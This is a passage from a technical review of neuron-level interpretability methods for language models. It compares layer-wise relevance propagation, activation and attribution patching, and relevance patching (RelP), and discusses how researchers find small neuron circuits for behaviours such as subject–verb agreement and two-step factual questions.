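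The second behaviour was repetition, which Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues measured by dividing the number of different tokens in a response by its length, so a four-token phrase repeated three times scores $4/12 = 0.33$. They used 53 prompts with scores below 0.5. Deleting about 7,000 weights, 0.03 percent of those in the first matrix of the MLPs, made the responses more varied on average with little loss in perplexity. Deleting 20 neurons also worked, and LRP again did better than the gradient and Wanda. However, some of the prompts were "Repeat this forever:" and "Copy this:", for which a repetitive response is arguably the right one. The researchers recommend deleting weights to reduce repetition, but note that the best kind of unit and the best layers vary from case to case.

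### Do the selected neurons keep their function?

If a neuron has a real function in a model, some of that function should survive further training. Le and Li tested this with the language neurons they had selected by relevance in LLaMA2-7B. Without recomputing relevance, they zeroed the same neurons in the chat version of the model, which developers had trained further to hold conversations.

Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons in the chat model lowered accuracy on the Vietnamese reading test from 41 to 29 percent, and on the English test from 47 to 44 percent. In the original model, English accuracy fell by 11 points, so the neurons' effect had become more specific to Vietnamese. Le and Li report no results for zeroing random neurons in the chat model, so it is unclear how much of the 12-point drop in Vietnamese would occur with any set of this size.

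The results are less clear for the chat model's free answers, which GPT-4o graded from 1 to 10. Removing the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Vietnamese grade from 7.0 to 4.9 and barely changed the English grade (from 8.0 to 7.9). But removing the neurons that relevance had singled out for English lowered the Vietnamese grade more (from 7.0 to 3.2) than the English grade (from 8.0 to 5.9).

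## Comparison with activation patching

Deleting a unit can put a model into a state that no real text would produce. Interpretability researchers often avoid this with activation patching, which replaces the unit's value with the one it takes on a different text. Many treat the resulting change in the output as the standard measure of the unit's causal effect, so a good test of relevance is how well it predicts that change.

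### Borrowing an activation from another input

Activation patching needs two prompts and a number that measures the behaviour of interest. In one pair from *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), the first prompt mentions Barcelona and the second Beijing, and the model must name the country. The experimenter runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations from the second. The experimenter then runs the model on the first prompt again, but replaces one neuron's activation at one token with its stored value. If "Spain" becomes less likely, the neuron helps the model distinguish the two cases.

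With $a_j$ for the neuron's activation on the original input and $a'_j$ for its activation on the second one, the patching effect is

$$\Delta_j = f(a) - f(a_{j \leftarrow a'_j}).$$

Ablation to zero is the special case $a'_j = 0$. Many papers subtract in the other order, which only flips the signs.

Activation patching takes a lot of computation because every unit needs its own run of the model. Kramár and colleagues count each neuron at each token as a separate unit, which gives 2.7 billion units for the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt. At a thousand runs per second, patching them all would take a month for a single pair of prompts.

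### Estimating the effect from a gradient

In 2022 Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching, which multiplies the change in activation by the gradient on the original input:

$$\Delta_j \approx (a_j - a'_j)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}$$

This estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all neurons at once. It is exact if the output is linear in the neuron between the two values.

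Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching estimates for individual MLP neurons in Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They patched the neurons with the largest estimates first and counted the runs needed to find the neurons with the largest true effects. Attribution patching needed fewer runs than the alternatives they tried, such as patching random groups of neurons. It was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text.

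The method still missed a few important neurons. Some errors occur when a neuron's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. Overstating the indirect effect by 10 percent gives $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$, a tenth of the true value. Other errors occur where a function is flat at the original activation but not at the new one. These mainly affect the queries and keys in attention.

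### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the change in activation but replace the gradient with LRP's coefficient. Since a neuron's relevance is $R_j = a_j c_j$, the new score is

$$\text{RelP}_j = (a_j - a'_j)\,c_j = R_j - a'_j c_j.$$

Ordinary relevance is relevance patching with the second activation set to zero. Relevance patching computes the coefficient from the original input alone and uses the second input only for its activations. It takes the same amount of computation as attribution patching.

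The second input can change the neurons' ranking completely. In the three-neuron network from the first section, the activations are 3, 1 and 1 and the weights are 2, −1 and 1. Suppose the second input produces activations of 3, 4 and 0, which lowers the output from 6 to 2.

| Score | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, basic rule | 6 | −1 | 1 | 6 |
| True patching effect | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
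| RelP, basic rule | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| RelP, α1β0 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Neuron 1 has the highest relevance but the lowest patching effect, because it is equally active on both inputs and so doesn't contribute to the difference between their outputs. Neuron 2 lowers the output on both inputs, but less on the original one, so it accounts for most of the difference. RelP with the basic rule reproduces the true effects here because the network is linear. With α1β0, RelP estimates no effect for neuron 2 because the neuron's coefficient is zero.

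Unlike ordinary relevance, RelP can give a nonzero score to a neuron that is inactive on the original input but active on the second.

In a non-linear network, it isn't obvious that LRP's coefficient should be more accurate than the gradient. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen et al., 2025) gives an example in which a model multiplies an input of 3 separately by 4 and by 5, then multiplies the results to get $12 \cdot 15 = 180$. The gradient is 120, so attribution patching predicts that setting the input to zero will lower the output by 360, twice the true amount. Halving the gradient at the product, as AttnLRP does, gives the correct decrease of 180.

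This correction is exact only for a change to zero. If the second input is 2, the output falls by 100 to 80, while the gradient predicts a drop of 120 and the halved gradient predicts a drop of 60. In this example, the plain gradient is closer whenever the activation keeps more than half of its value. Activation functions pose a similar problem, since LRP's ratio $g(z)/z$ describes a step to zero and the slope describes a very small step. Whether RelP improves on attribution patching therefore depends on how far apart the two inputs are.

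### Finding the indirect object

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with true patching on indirect object identification, the task from the previous section, in which John gives a drink to Mary. They built 100 pairs of prompts, where the second prompt in each pair changes only the two people's roles, which are swapped. As the output, they used the difference between the two names' logits.

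They patched attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, which is the running vector that all layers add to. The table shows each method's Pearson correlation with the true patching effects, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 → 0.993 | 0.961 → 0.982 | 0.671 → 0.884 |
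| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 → 0.967 | 0.981 → 0.986 | 0.728 → 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 → 0.948 | 0.879 → 0.903 | 0.695 → 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 → 0.981 | 0.933 → 0.965 | 0.684 → 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |

RelP does better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The paper's abstract highlights the most extreme one, 0.956 against 0.006 for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large. For attention outputs, RelP raises the correlation by at most 0.032 in five models and lowers it slightly in GPT-2 Small. The results are weakest for the largest model, Qwen2-7B. Its best correlation is 0.622, so RelP accounts for at most 39 percent of the variation in the true effects.

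Attribution patching can also be accurate at most layers and still have a correlation near zero. Suppose five layers have true effects of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an estimate gets the last four right but gives the first layer 10. The correlation is then −0.45. Something like this may have happened in the GPT-2 models, where Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found attribution patching particularly unreliable at the first MLP.

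For the GPT-2 and Pythia models, the version of RelP tested differs from attribution patching only in holding the divisor in normalisation constant and using the ratio $g(z)/z$ for activation functions. For Qwen2 and Gemma2, it also halves the gradient at gates. Linear layers follow the basic rule, and attention has no special rule. The table is therefore evidence for these changes to the gradient, but not for α1β0, the γ-rule or AttnLRP's treatment of attention.

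### From whole layers to single neurons

These correlations are for entire layer outputs, because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues added up the scores over all the numbers in each output vector. An MLP's output is the sum of its neurons' activations times their output weights $w_j$, plus a bias. If $m$ and $m'$ are the outputs on the two inputs and $\rho$ is the vector of coefficients for them, the bias drops out of the difference and

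$$(m - m')\cdot\rho = \sum_j (a_j - a'_j)\,(w_j \cdot \rho) = \sum_j \text{RelP}_j.$$

The score of an MLP layer is thus the sum of its neurons' scores, and the experiment tests only this sum. If two neurons have true effects of 3 and −1 but RelP gives them scores of −1 and 3, the layer's score is still 2. The correlation for layers can therefore be 0.99 even if RelP ranks the neurons within them poorly.

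There is also a reason RelP's advantage might shrink for single neurons. Suppose the running vector is (1, 0) on the original input and (0, 1) on the second, and the model divides this vector by its length and outputs the first component. Replacing the whole vector lowers the output from 1 to 0. The gradient at (1, 0) is zero, so attribution patching predicts no effect. The length is 1 on both inputs, so holding it constant correctly predicts a drop of 1.

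If patching one neuron changes the vector only from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0), the first component is still 1 after the division, so the true effect is zero. Attribution patching correctly predicts zero, but RelP predicts 0.1. The two methods agree when a neuron moves the vector at right angles to its current direction, which may be more common in a vector with thousands of components. Still, a method that is better for whole layers is not necessarily better for neurons. Kramár and colleagues likewise cite Nanda's suggestion that attribution patching may perform worse on large components, because bigger changes have more non-linear effects.

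Rezaei Jafari and colleagues do not report correlations for individual neurons. Measuring them is feasible, since Kramár and colleagues have already patched single neurons to check attribution patching. Repeating their experiment with LRP's coefficient would directly test whether RelP ranks neurons better than the plain gradient does.

### Subject–verb agreement

In their second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used smaller units to look for the parts of Pythia-70M that match a verb to its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". Most of these units were features from sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature usually involves many neurons.

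They kept the units with scores above a threshold, set the rest to their average values, and measured how much of the behaviour remained. If $m(C)$ is the model's preference for the correct verb with only circuit $C$ intact, $m(M)$ is the preference of the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference with every unit averaged, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

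For example, if the full model's preference is 0.8, the averaged model's is 0 and the circuit's is 0.6, the faithfulness is 0.75. They chose the units on 300 sentences and tested them on 100 others.

RelP found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, which used ten steps and so needed several times as much computation. About 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour. Explaining half of the behaviour took about 1,500 neurons, and RelP did somewhat better than integrated gradients at the neuron level.

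That last result probably doesn't supply the missing evidence about neurons, because the units it tested don't seem to be the ones after the non-linearity. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, note that earlier work of this kind used the components of an MLP's output vector, and they claim to be the first to apply RelP to individual MLP neurons. A faithfulness score also measures a whole circuit, so it doesn't depend on how the units within the circuit are ranked or on whether any unit's relevance score matches the effect of patching it.

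### Choosing the second input

A patching effect depends on the contrast between two particular prompts. If the prompts differ only in who gives the drink, a neuron that detects drinks has the same activation on both and gets a score of zero, even if the model could not do the task without it. Replacing "drink" with "book" in the second prompt could give the same neuron a large score. Computing relevance for the difference between two logits does not remove the dependence on a contrast, because it still compares each activation with zero.

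Often there is no natural second input. In those cases, Arora and colleagues set RelP's baseline to zero, which gives ordinary relevance. If the baseline were the neuron's average activation, RelP would estimate the effect of setting the neuron to its mean.

It also matters which input supplies the context. The experiments above insert activations from the second input into the original run, but one can instead restore original activations in a run on the second input. The two-neuron networks from the second section show how much this can change the result. Suppose both neurons are 1 on the original input and 0 on the second. The first two columns give the effect of patching one neuron:

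| Network | Original run, one neuron changed to 0 | Second run, one neuron restored to 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both neurons needed | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either neuron suffices | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

In each network, patching detects the neurons in one direction but not the other. The average of the two effects equals the Shapley value in these networks. An estimate from one backward pass, whether by RelP or attribution patching, normally covers only one direction.

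### Redundancy and the limits of patching

True patching is also an imperfect standard for importance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a patched value may not fit its new context, that redundant circuits may exist, and that a behaviour may depend on a combination of many units. It recommends combining patching with ablation, new prompts and control patches of unrelated units.

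Edin and colleagues found a common source of redundancy in attention. Suppose two tokens each have an attention weight of 0.5 and a value of 1, and a third has almost no weight and a value of 0. Blocking attention to either of the first two shifts its weight to the other, so the output stays at 1. The output changes only when both are blocked. They found such cases in every input they examined, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 per input, depending on the model and dataset.

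Their own method, GIM, is designed to estimate the joint effect of changing several units. It combines two LRP rules, which treat the divisor in normalisation as constant and halve the gradient at products, with a softened softmax in the backward pass. They tested it on a public benchmark that measures how much of a model's performance is preserved by circuits of different sizes. The units in this test are the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, and higher scores are better.

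| Method | GPT-2, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True patching, one connection at a time | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |

On Qwen-2.5, GIM and integrated gradients both found better circuits than the true patching effects (first row), which such methods are usually meant to approximate. Even a perfect estimate of single patching effects would therefore have done worse than these two methods. So RelP's correlation with patching is good evidence about the effect of changing one unit, but weaker evidence about which group of units a model needs. GIM's lead depends on the measure, since it was only about as good as integrated gradients on the benchmark's second score, which ignores the signs of the attributions.

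### Other models and tasks

The accuracy of gradient estimates varies greatly between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.097 in π0.5, even after excluding one type of instruction change that had lowered it. The paper warns against assuming that attribution patching's accuracy carries over to a new architecture. The comparison did not include RelP, but RelP's correlations in the table above also vary, from 0.549 to 0.993.

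*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) applied RelP and a form of integrated gradients to six tasks, including arithmetic, logic and science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. Both methods are meant to approximate activation patching, but their scores for attention heads and MLP blocks had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 on the same prompt. If two rankings each have a correlation of $r$ with the true effects, their correlation with each other must be at least $2r^2 - 1$. At least one of the methods therefore has a rank correlation of no more than 0.82 with the true effects.

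To find out which components mattered, Li and Subramani selected those that ranked in the top 10 percent on at least half of the prompts for a task, and set them to zero. As a baseline, they zeroed the same number of random components of the same types. The loss beyond this baseline was 56 percent of the original accuracy for components chosen by integrated gradients, but only 11 percent for those chosen by RelP. When they used averages instead of zeros, the figures were 59 and 14 percent.

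This is much less favourable to RelP than the correlations on indirect objects. However, the two studies used slightly different methods. Unlike Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, Li and Subramani held attention weights constant and computed the coefficients on the altered prompt instead of the original one. They also drew the random components from those RelP had not selected. If RelP left out an MLP block that every task needs, the random set could contain it and do almost as much damage as the selected set.

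## Neuron circuits in language models

The experiments in the previous section mostly scored attention heads and whole layers. Researchers studying neuron circuits instead score every MLP neuron's importance to a behaviour, take the highest-scoring neurons as a candidate circuit, and intervene on the whole group to test whether it produces the behaviour. They usually treat the same neuron at two tokens as two separate units, so a neuron can belong to the circuit at a sentence's subject but not at its verb.

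### Keeping only the circuit, or removing it

A sufficiency test leaves the circuit's neurons unchanged and sets every other neuron to its average activation. A necessity test sets the circuit's neurons to their averages and leaves the others unchanged. Arora and colleagues report both results on the faithfulness scale from the previous section. A perfect circuit scores 1 on the sufficiency test and 0 on the necessity test.

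A circuit can pass one test and fail the other. The table covers the two small networks from the second section, with neuron 1 alone as the circuit and zero used in place of the average.

| Network | Output with only neuron 1 | Output without neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both neurons needed | 0 | 0 |
| Either neuron suffices | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 is necessary but not sufficient if the network needs both neurons, and sufficient but not necessary if either one is enough. In both cases, only the pair is both necessary and sufficient.

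Some researchers use "sufficiency" for a different test. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, follow subject–verb agreement through the training of several Pythia models, using pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". Let $G$ be the log-probability of "is" minus that of "are" on the first sentence, and $G'$ the same difference on the second. They measure $G$ again after setting the circuit to its average activations ($G_{\text{avg}}$) and after giving it its activations from the second sentence ($G_{\text{swap}}$):

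$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{avg}}}{G}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G - G_{\text{swap}}}{G - G'}$$

This sufficiency test is activation patching applied to a group of neurons, and its result can contradict that of the test that keeps only the circuit. In the previous section's patching example, changing neuron 1 alone had an effect of 1 when the network needs both neurons and 0 when either one is enough. The table's first column has these two values reversed.

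### A hundred neurons for subject–verb agreement

Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to match a verb to its subject. The model has about 460,000 MLP neurons. For each of four sentence types, they scored units on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the units with the highest scores, and tested circuits of different sizes on 40 new pairs.

Earlier work of this kind scored components of the MLP's output vector, usually with integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues changed both the unit and the scoring method, and they tested enough combinations to separate the two effects:

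| Change | Held fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| From output components to neurons | Integrated gradients | Circuits about 100 times smaller |
| From integrated gradients to RelP | Neurons | Smaller again, level with autoencoder features |
| From integrated gradients to RelP | Autoencoder features of MLP outputs | Slight improvement |
| From integrated gradients to RelP | Autoencoder features of the residual stream | No improvement |

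Most of the gain comes from the choice of unit. Neuron circuits found with integrated gradients were somewhat larger than circuits of sparse-autoencoder features, and RelP eliminated the difference. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both tests, and Arora and colleagues consider about 100 enough to control the behaviour.

They suggest that neurons work better as units because the non-linearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes the model more likely to store meaningful quantities in single neurons. Nothing comparable favours the individual components of the output vector. Neuron scores also had more extreme values, so a few neurons accounted for more of the total.

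Neurons also had an advantage over output components in Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In Llama, this advantage also held for ordinary relevance, which is computed from single sentences.

This is better evidence about neurons than the correlations for whole layers, but it doesn't show that LRP's changes to the gradient are responsible, because the neuron experiments compare RelP with integrated gradients, not with plain attribution patching. On a public benchmark with attention heads and MLP blocks as units, RelP and attribution patching tied with an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.74 for random selection. The circuit's small size of 100 neurons also doesn't count the attention heads, which all remain active because the test sets only MLP neurons to their averages.

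### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also studied questions that take two steps, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", in the chat version of the model. They computed ordinary relevance for the sum of the five highest logits and kept the neurons that held at least 0.5 percent of it. For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. They hand-picked 23 of these whose automatically generated descriptions looked meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

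They then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states, as expected if these neurons hold the intermediate answer. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's first choice, but scaling the state group did not, although each of its neurons had passed the threshold. The scores may still be correct, because a neuron that raises all five top logits equally has high relevance for their sum but can't change which one is largest.

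One neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, was tested on all 50 questions of this kind. It had the highest score in the "say a capital" group. On most of the questions, scaling its activation by factors between 0 and 2 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas. This is stronger evidence than the ice-bear example in Phi-1.5, which used a few chosen prompts. But the neuron was selected partly for its description. Steering equally relevant neurons whose descriptions don't suggest what effect they have would show how well relevance alone predicts a neuron's effect.

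### Eighteen neurons in Pythia-1b

Yao and colleagues call RelP a "hypothesis generator" and use interventions to decide which neurons belong in the circuit. They scored the MLP neurons of Pythia-1b on 400 sentence pairs and added a few neurons identified by another method, which gave 21 candidates. They then removed three neurons one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal changed necessity and sufficiency least. This left ten neurons at the subject and eight where the model predicts the verb. The circuit consists of these 18 neurons and one attention head, which carries the subject's grammatical number to the verb.

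On 192 new pairs, the model's preference for the correct verb, $G$, averaged 3.48. Setting the circuit's activations to their averages lowered $G$ to 0.76, so the necessity is $(3.48 - 0.76)/3.48$, or 78 percent. Swapping in the activations from the partner sentence lowered $G$ to −2.29, a sufficiency of 83 percent. Doing the same to the head and every neuron in the same range of layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons, gave a necessity of 83 percent and a sufficiency of 88 percent.

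However, the head alone scores 67 and 68 percent, so these figures don't measure the neurons by themselves. Without the head, it takes roughly the 31 highest-scoring neurons at the subject to reach 50 percent on both tests. Early in training, when the model was already 99 percent accurate, it took about 555. We therefore can't tell from a model's accuracy whether a behaviour depends on many neurons or few.

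All 18 neurons in the circuit are among the top 35 under both RelP and integrated gradients, and the two methods share 44 of their top 50. The high RelP ranks are partly expected because RelP supplied most of the candidates, but integrated gradients didn't supply any. Some of the other 17 neurons in the top 35 may be redundant. Others may be at the preposition, which the circuit excludes by design even though neurons there also carry the subject's number.

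Five of the 18 neurons work against agreement, so a neuron's role can't be inferred from its high rank alone. Averaging out any one of the five raises $G$ by 3 to 7 percent, and averaging out all five raises it by 25 percent. A ranking by signed relevance would put such neurons at the bottom, so the top 35 were presumably chosen by absolute value.

The ten neurons at the subject respond to plural nouns. Their average activations are about −0.1 for singular nouns and between 1 and 3.6 for plural ones. Their relevance on "The key" is therefore close to zero, although activating them would make the model more likely to predict "are". The scores identify these neurons because half of the subjects in the reference samples are plural.

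Both tests so far change the circuit itself. In another test, Yao and colleagues left the circuit unchanged and replaced the activations of the other neurons in the same layers and positions with their activations from unrelated sentences. $G$ was 3.68 when the subjects of those sentences had the same grammatical number and 3.54 when they had the opposite number. The circuit can therefore maintain the correct preference even when the surrounding neurons' activations come from sentences with the opposite number.

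The circuit also worked on other sentence types, where its necessity was 67 to 86 percent, and on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, where it was 73 percent. But when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", sufficiency fell to 42 percent. The neurons that read out grammatical number seem to do so only directly after a noun, and all the reference samples had a noun right before the verb.

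### Crediting the same effect twice

Ranking neurons from different layers in one list counts some contributions more than once, and conservation doesn't prevent this. A neuron's relevance includes what it contributes through neurons in later layers, and those neurons receive relevance for the same contribution. Suppose neuron A adds 1 to the output directly, and neuron B in a later layer receives A's signal and adds 2 more. The output is 3, and the 2 added by B counts toward the relevance of both neurons.

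| Score | Neuron A | Neuron B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance through all later layers | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Relevance with later MLPs blocked | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ablation effect | 3 | 2 | 5 |

In this example, relevance propagated through all later layers matches ablation, but it counts the 2 from B twice. Yao and colleagues instead blocked the backward pass through all other MLPs, so relevance reached a neuron only through the running vector and the attention layers. This removes the double credit but ranks A below B, although B has no effect without A. They warn that blocking underweights neurons that act through later MLPs, while not blocking can credit an earlier and a later neuron with the same effect.

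Repeating the scoring without blocking kept 42 of the top 50 neurons, but only 356 of the top 1,024. All 18 neurons of the circuit stayed in the top 35. Blocking therefore makes little difference to which neurons rank in the first few dozen, but a large difference further down the ranking.

Arora and colleagues also had to choose between direct and total effects when they scored the connections between neurons. They started from 1,000 neurons, which gave up to 500,000 possible connections per example. Counting only direct effects produced better circuits than letting relevance pass through intermediate MLPs, and about 100,000 connections preserved more than 80 percent of the behaviour. Direct effects suit connections because a route from neuron A through B to C is already counted as two connections, A to B and B to C. Ablating a neuron removes both its direct and indirect effects, so a neuron's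 total effect is closer to what ablation measures.

### The same neurons on other prompts and other tasks

A circuit for a task should contain the same neurons on different prompts, and those neurons should matter more for that task than for others. Li and Subramani tested whether neuron circuits meet both requirements, as they did for the heads and MLP blocks in the previous section. For each prompt, they selected the 10 percent of neurons with the highest scores. They defined a task's circuit as the neurons selected on at least half of its prompts.

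They measured consistency by the average share of a prompt's selection that belongs to the task's circuit. For specificity, they took the accuracy a task loses without its own circuit and subtracted the average loss from removing another task's circuit. These are the averages over six tasks for Gemma-2-2B, with scores from a form of integrated gradients:

| Units | Consistency | Specificity | Units per circuit |
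|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 91% or more on every task | −0.2% | about 23 |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% | 2,242 |
| Autoencoder features | 17.3% | 28.3% | 226 |

Most of the neurons that score high on one prompt therefore do not recur across the task. Those that do are fairly specific to their task. Removing a task's own neurons eliminated all accuracy on addition and 55 to 72 percent of the accuracy on three multiple-choice tasks. Removing another task's neurons reduced accuracy on these tasks by 26 to 31 percent.

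The feature circuits are ten times smaller than the neuron circuits, but much of the difference comes from how Li and Subramani set the circuit sizes. For neurons, they took 10 percent of all those in the model, about 24,000 per prompt. For features, they took 10 percent of only those with a non-zero score, which is between 1,000 and 3,000. The difference is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the finding that neurons and features give equally small circuits.

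RelP did about as well as integrated gradients on neurons. Across five models, removing the neurons chosen by RelP lowered accuracy by 50 percent of its original value beyond the drop from a random control, compared with 49 percent for integrated gradients. Specificity was 27 percentage points for RelP and 29 for integrated gradients. RelP's poor results on heads and MLP blocks therefore don't extend to neurons.

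Yet the two methods chose largely different neurons. Outside the addition task, at most 30 percent of the neurons chosen by either method were chosen by both. By the same measure, the two top-50 lists in Pythia-1b overlap by 79 percent. The methods seem to agree on a short list for one narrow behaviour and to diverge when they select thousands of neurons. As in the pruning experiments, two quite different groups of neurons can be about equally necessary.

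In indirect object identification, removing the task's neurons left accuracy unchanged, and a test on autoencoder features suggests why. Removing the 256 features that recurred across prompts also had no effect, but removing each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts. Averaging relevance over reference samples could likewise hide units that matter only for particular prompts.

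A neuron may also score highly on every task. Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons from their circuits by hand because these were always active and appeared in every dataset. Yao and colleagues excluded the first MLP layer from their search because replacing its output at the subject with an average damaged the model generally. The replacement raised prediction error by about 0.8, while doing the same to the sixth MLP layer changed almost nothing.

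Neurons that serve every task may be among the most important in the model, in the sense that the model can't work without them, but they don't explain how it finds the capital of Texas. Relevance for a single output can't distinguish them from neurons that serve only that task. Which kind counts as more important depends on the purpose. Someone compressing a model must keep the general neurons, while someone trying to change one behaviour should avoid changing them.

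The baseline partly determines whether general neurons appear in a circuit. In the capitals task the baseline was zero, so an always-active neuron could receive a large score. Li and Subramani compared each prompt with an altered version, so a neuron with the same activation on both prompts received a score of zero. This may be one reason their neuron circuits for different tasks hardly overlapped, except those for two sets of science questions from the same source.

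Researchers can also look for specific neurons by comparing relevance across inputs. For addition, Arora and colleagues measured how well a neuron's relevance separates sums that end in a given digit from all other sums. A neuron with the same relevance on every sum separates them no better than chance, however large that relevance is. They found neurons that track the sum's last digit, its tens digit, or whether it is even.

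### A filter before causal tests

The evidence supports using relevance to choose which neurons to test much more strongly than it supports using relevance as a final measure of importance. Yao and colleagues took about 40 seconds to score all the MLP neurons of Pythia-1b at one position, and one or two seconds for each causal test of a group. At that speed, testing 35 candidates chosen by relevance takes about a minute, while testing all 131,072 neurons one at a time would take 36 to 73 hours per position and would still miss redundant pairs.

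Relevance can serve as a final measure of a neuron's importance only if the order and size of individual scores are right, but these studies mostly test groups of neurons. The scores also depend on the choice of baseline and on how later MLPs are treated. These choices have little influence on the first 50 neurons in the ranking but more on the next thousand. Human judgement also played a part in choosing 23 of 257 neurons for the Dallas question and in adding candidates for the agreement circuit.

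Filtering by relevance can also miss neurons, and causal tests of the selected candidates won't find them. All three studies hold the attention weights constant in RelP's backward pass, so they underestimate neurons that act through queries and keys. The necessity test shows roughly how much was missed, because any behaviour that remains without the circuit must come from elsewhere. In Pythia-1b, removing the circuit eliminated 78 percent of the preference for the correct verb, and removing everything in the same layers and positions eliminated 83 percent. The filter therefore seems to have missed little in those layers and positions, and most of the remaining preference comes from parts that the search had excluded, such as a second attention head and the neurons at the preposition.
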